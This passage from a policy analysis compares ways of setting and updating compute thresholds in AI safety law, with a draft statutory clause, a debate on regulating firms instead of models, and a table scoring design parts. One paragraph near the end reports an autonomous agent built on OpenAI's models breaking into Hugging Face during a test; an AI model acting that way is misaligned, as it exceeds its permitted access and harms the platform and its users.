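The rate of progress matters even more. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold a year instead of threefold, the right threshold falls below the mixed design's floor in about 15 months. The mixed design's score for an audit then rises to 22.3, which is worse than lower-only authority's 19.7. Letting the floor fall sixfold each year and making the automatic cut equally large would reduce the mixed design's score to 14.9, but an agency that wanted more reach could then lower the threshold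 to 10^24.

The computation needed may fall even faster than sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models with similar abilities and found that it fell by between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, though they consider this method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the right threshold would be about 5 × 10^20 after three years, and none of the eight designs would be much use. *The Closing Window* also says that if algorithms keep improving, regulation based on computation will probably stop working at some point, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

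The result for notify-and-wait depends almost entirely on Congress. If Congress reliably stopped both biased agencies during the 60 days, the score for an audit would fall from 21.0 to 11.0, which is better than the mixed design's score. The history of the export threshold gives little reason to expect that, but a Congress and president who agreed might do better.

### A draft clause

The mixed design could be written as follows, for a law aimed at a fixed danger.

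1. *Threshold.* The compute threshold is 10^26 operations.
2. *Purpose.* The Secretary shall use the powers in this section to cover models that could substantially help a person cause mass casualties, and to leave out models that pose little risk of doing so.
3. *Range.* The Secretary may by rule set the threshold at any number from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, and may reverse an earlier change.
4. *Lowering.* A rule that lowers the threshold takes effect on publication, without prior comment and despite any waiting period in another law. The Secretary shall accept comments for 60 days and confirm, change or withdraw the rule within 180 days. A newly covered developer has 180 days to complete its first audit.
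5. *Raising.* A rule that raises the threshold requires prior notice and comment. It takes effect 60 days after the Secretary sends the responsible committees of Congress a complete report. The report must list the known models that the rule would exempt, the results of safety tests on a sample of them, and the companies that asked for the change.
6. *Yearly decision.* By each anniversary of this Act, the Secretary shall publish a decision to raise, lower or keep the threshold, with reasons and supporting data. If the Secretary does not, the threshold falls that day to one-third of its level, but not below 10^25.
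7. *Exemptions and counting.* The Secretary may not use an exemption, a definition or a method of counting to exclude a model that the Secretary could not exclude by changing the threshold.
8. *Expiry.* Paragraphs 3 to 6 expire two years after enactment unless Congress extends them by law. The threshold is then 10^26 or the number in force, whichever is lower.

The second paragraph follows Arnold and Bernardo, who recommend a purpose clause to guard against overreach. They also suggest that the agency exclude models that it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". The phrase "despite any waiting period" is there because the Congressional Review Act would otherwise delay a major decrease by 60 days.

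Two years is a short term for such a power, but it means every Congress would vote on the band once and could move it to match the technology. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposal to block state AI rules for that long.

Several of the terms are weak. "Substantially help" could mean saving an expert a week or teaching a beginner to make a pathogen. Congress could name a particular test instead, but that test would go out of date too. "Known models" gives the Secretary a reason not to look for others, and "a sample" could consist of only the safest models.

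"Complete" is the riskiest word in the clause, because the waiting period depends on whether a report is complete and the clause doesn't say who decides that. Congress could let courts decide. It should be careful about giving the job to the GAO, because the GAO is part of the legislative branch, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the head of the GAO a binding role in cutting the federal budget.

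The word "keep" is also a problem, because a Secretary who wants to do nothing can avoid the automatic cut by publishing a short decision every year to keep the threshold at 10^26. The required reasons and data at least give a court something to review. The clause also doesn't define "operations." Paragraph 7 limits counting methods that exclude models, but nothing in the clause limits methods that include more of them, such as counting a free model's original training toward the total of every startup that adapts it.

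The clause also doesn't specify how much room to leave for improvements after a model's release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that such improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times more training compute, and suggests a safety buffer to allow for them. If tests showed that models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a buffer of that size would put the threshold between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the low end of that range is below the clause's floor.

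### Regulating firms instead of models

A more basic objection is that training compute is the wrong trigger, so it hardly matters who can change the threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

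They point out that some serious risks don't come from any one model's training. A company might fail to protect a new algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Training compute is getting harder to define, too. If a covered model helps invent a better design, and the company uses it to train another model below the threshold, it isn't obvious whether the law should cover the new one.

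Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The SEC's Form 13F threshold partly supports this, since its dollar amount went out of date far more slowly than a compute threshold is likely to. But AI spending may grow much faster than the stock market did.

They also raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities to keep each below $1 billion. They think courts and regulators could handle this, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and only a few firms are large enough to try it. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to smaller developers, and for this they "do not have any very good answer". A company that trained a dangerous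 model for $350,000 would be far below their threshold, whereas an agency that could lower a compute threshold would have a chance of covering it.

Other critics would keep thresholds but rely less on computation. One proposal is to rank models on several measures related to risk and examine the top 5 or 10 percent each year. The number of models examined would be fairly predictable, but an agency that chose the measures and their weights could change which models the law covers without changing the percentage.

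Defenders of compute thresholds have had to narrow their claims. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern is no longer reliable, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Arnold and Bernardo, writing before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper came out, made the narrower claim that if two models use the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one with more training compute usually does better. They preferred compute thresholds to developer-based ones, at least for the time being.

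*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate the computation used to run models, finds that no existing regime attaches a duty to that computation, but it still considers training compute a useful first filter. Heim and Koessler see capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds, not a replacement.

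The objection is a good reason not to rely on training compute alone, but a weaker reason to ignore who controls the threshold, because someone has to update a spending threshold too. A captured agency that was free to set any amount could raise it from $1 billion to $50 billion and exempt most of the industry. A band, a review date and a waiting period would be just as useful for a spending threshold.

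A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying duties to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, possibly with a spending test as well. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for its safety plans and audits. A large developer then can't escape its duties by releasing a smaller but equally capable model, so better algorithms weaken the law less. But raising the threshold becomes more harmful, because it can exempt a whole company instead of one model, which makes the ceiling on the threshold more important.

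Even the right threshold wouldn't be enough, because a bill's other terms also limit what it covers. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not cover it, whatever the cost threshold.

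### Would a complicated clause cause more delay?

Each condition in the draft gives a company something to argue about in court, such as whether the report was complete, or whether the Secretary "lowered" the threshold or only changed the counting method. A single sentence giving the agency full control would raise fewer such questions.

But short clauses cause disputes too. The argument over Form 13F was about the word "lesser", and the phone companies took their case to the Supreme Court because the law had no numerical limit. A lawsuit also doesn't normally suspend a rule unless a court agrees to pause it. Courts can enforce the draft's numbers more easily than words such as "complete" and "substantially", so the number of conditions that require judgment matters more than the length of the clause.

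Some of the added procedure should make the agency faster. The immediate decrease in paragraph 4 is a version of an interim final rule, a type of rule that *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends Congress expressly authorize for AI. The article also cites a survey in which all the federal agencies said that periodic reviews of their rules had led to improvements at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to conduct a review when they had a clear interval, such as every five years. The survey relied on self-reports, and none of the agencies was reviewing a compute threshold.

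A legislature that wants a simpler clause can see what each part contributes by removing one at a time and repeating the calculation for an audit.

| Part removed from the mixed design | Score for an audit (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1 |
| Automatic cut after a missed decision | 15.9 |
| Ceiling | 15.8 |
| Immediate lowering | 13.7 |
| 60-day wait before an increase | 12.1 |
| Floor | 11.9 |
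| Expiry after two years | 11.5 |

The automatic cut and the ceiling account for most of the combination's score. The wait doesn't change the score, because the ceiling already limits the increase in both cases where the agency raises the threshold. Any value the wait has would have to come from the report that Congress and the public receive.

The expiry date makes the score slightly worse, but only on the assumption that Congress always renews the band when it can. If Congress refused to renew it after the agency had raised the threshold to help industry, the threshold would return to 10^26 and the score would improve, falling to 8.1. The expiry date is therefore worth including if there is a reasonable chance that Congress would refuse renewal in that situation.

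Removing the floor also improves the score slightly, because the agency can then keep up with better algorithms. If the threshold triggers a ban on deployment, however, removing the floor worsens the score from 4.6 to 5.3, because an agency seeking more reach could then keep many more harmless models off the market.
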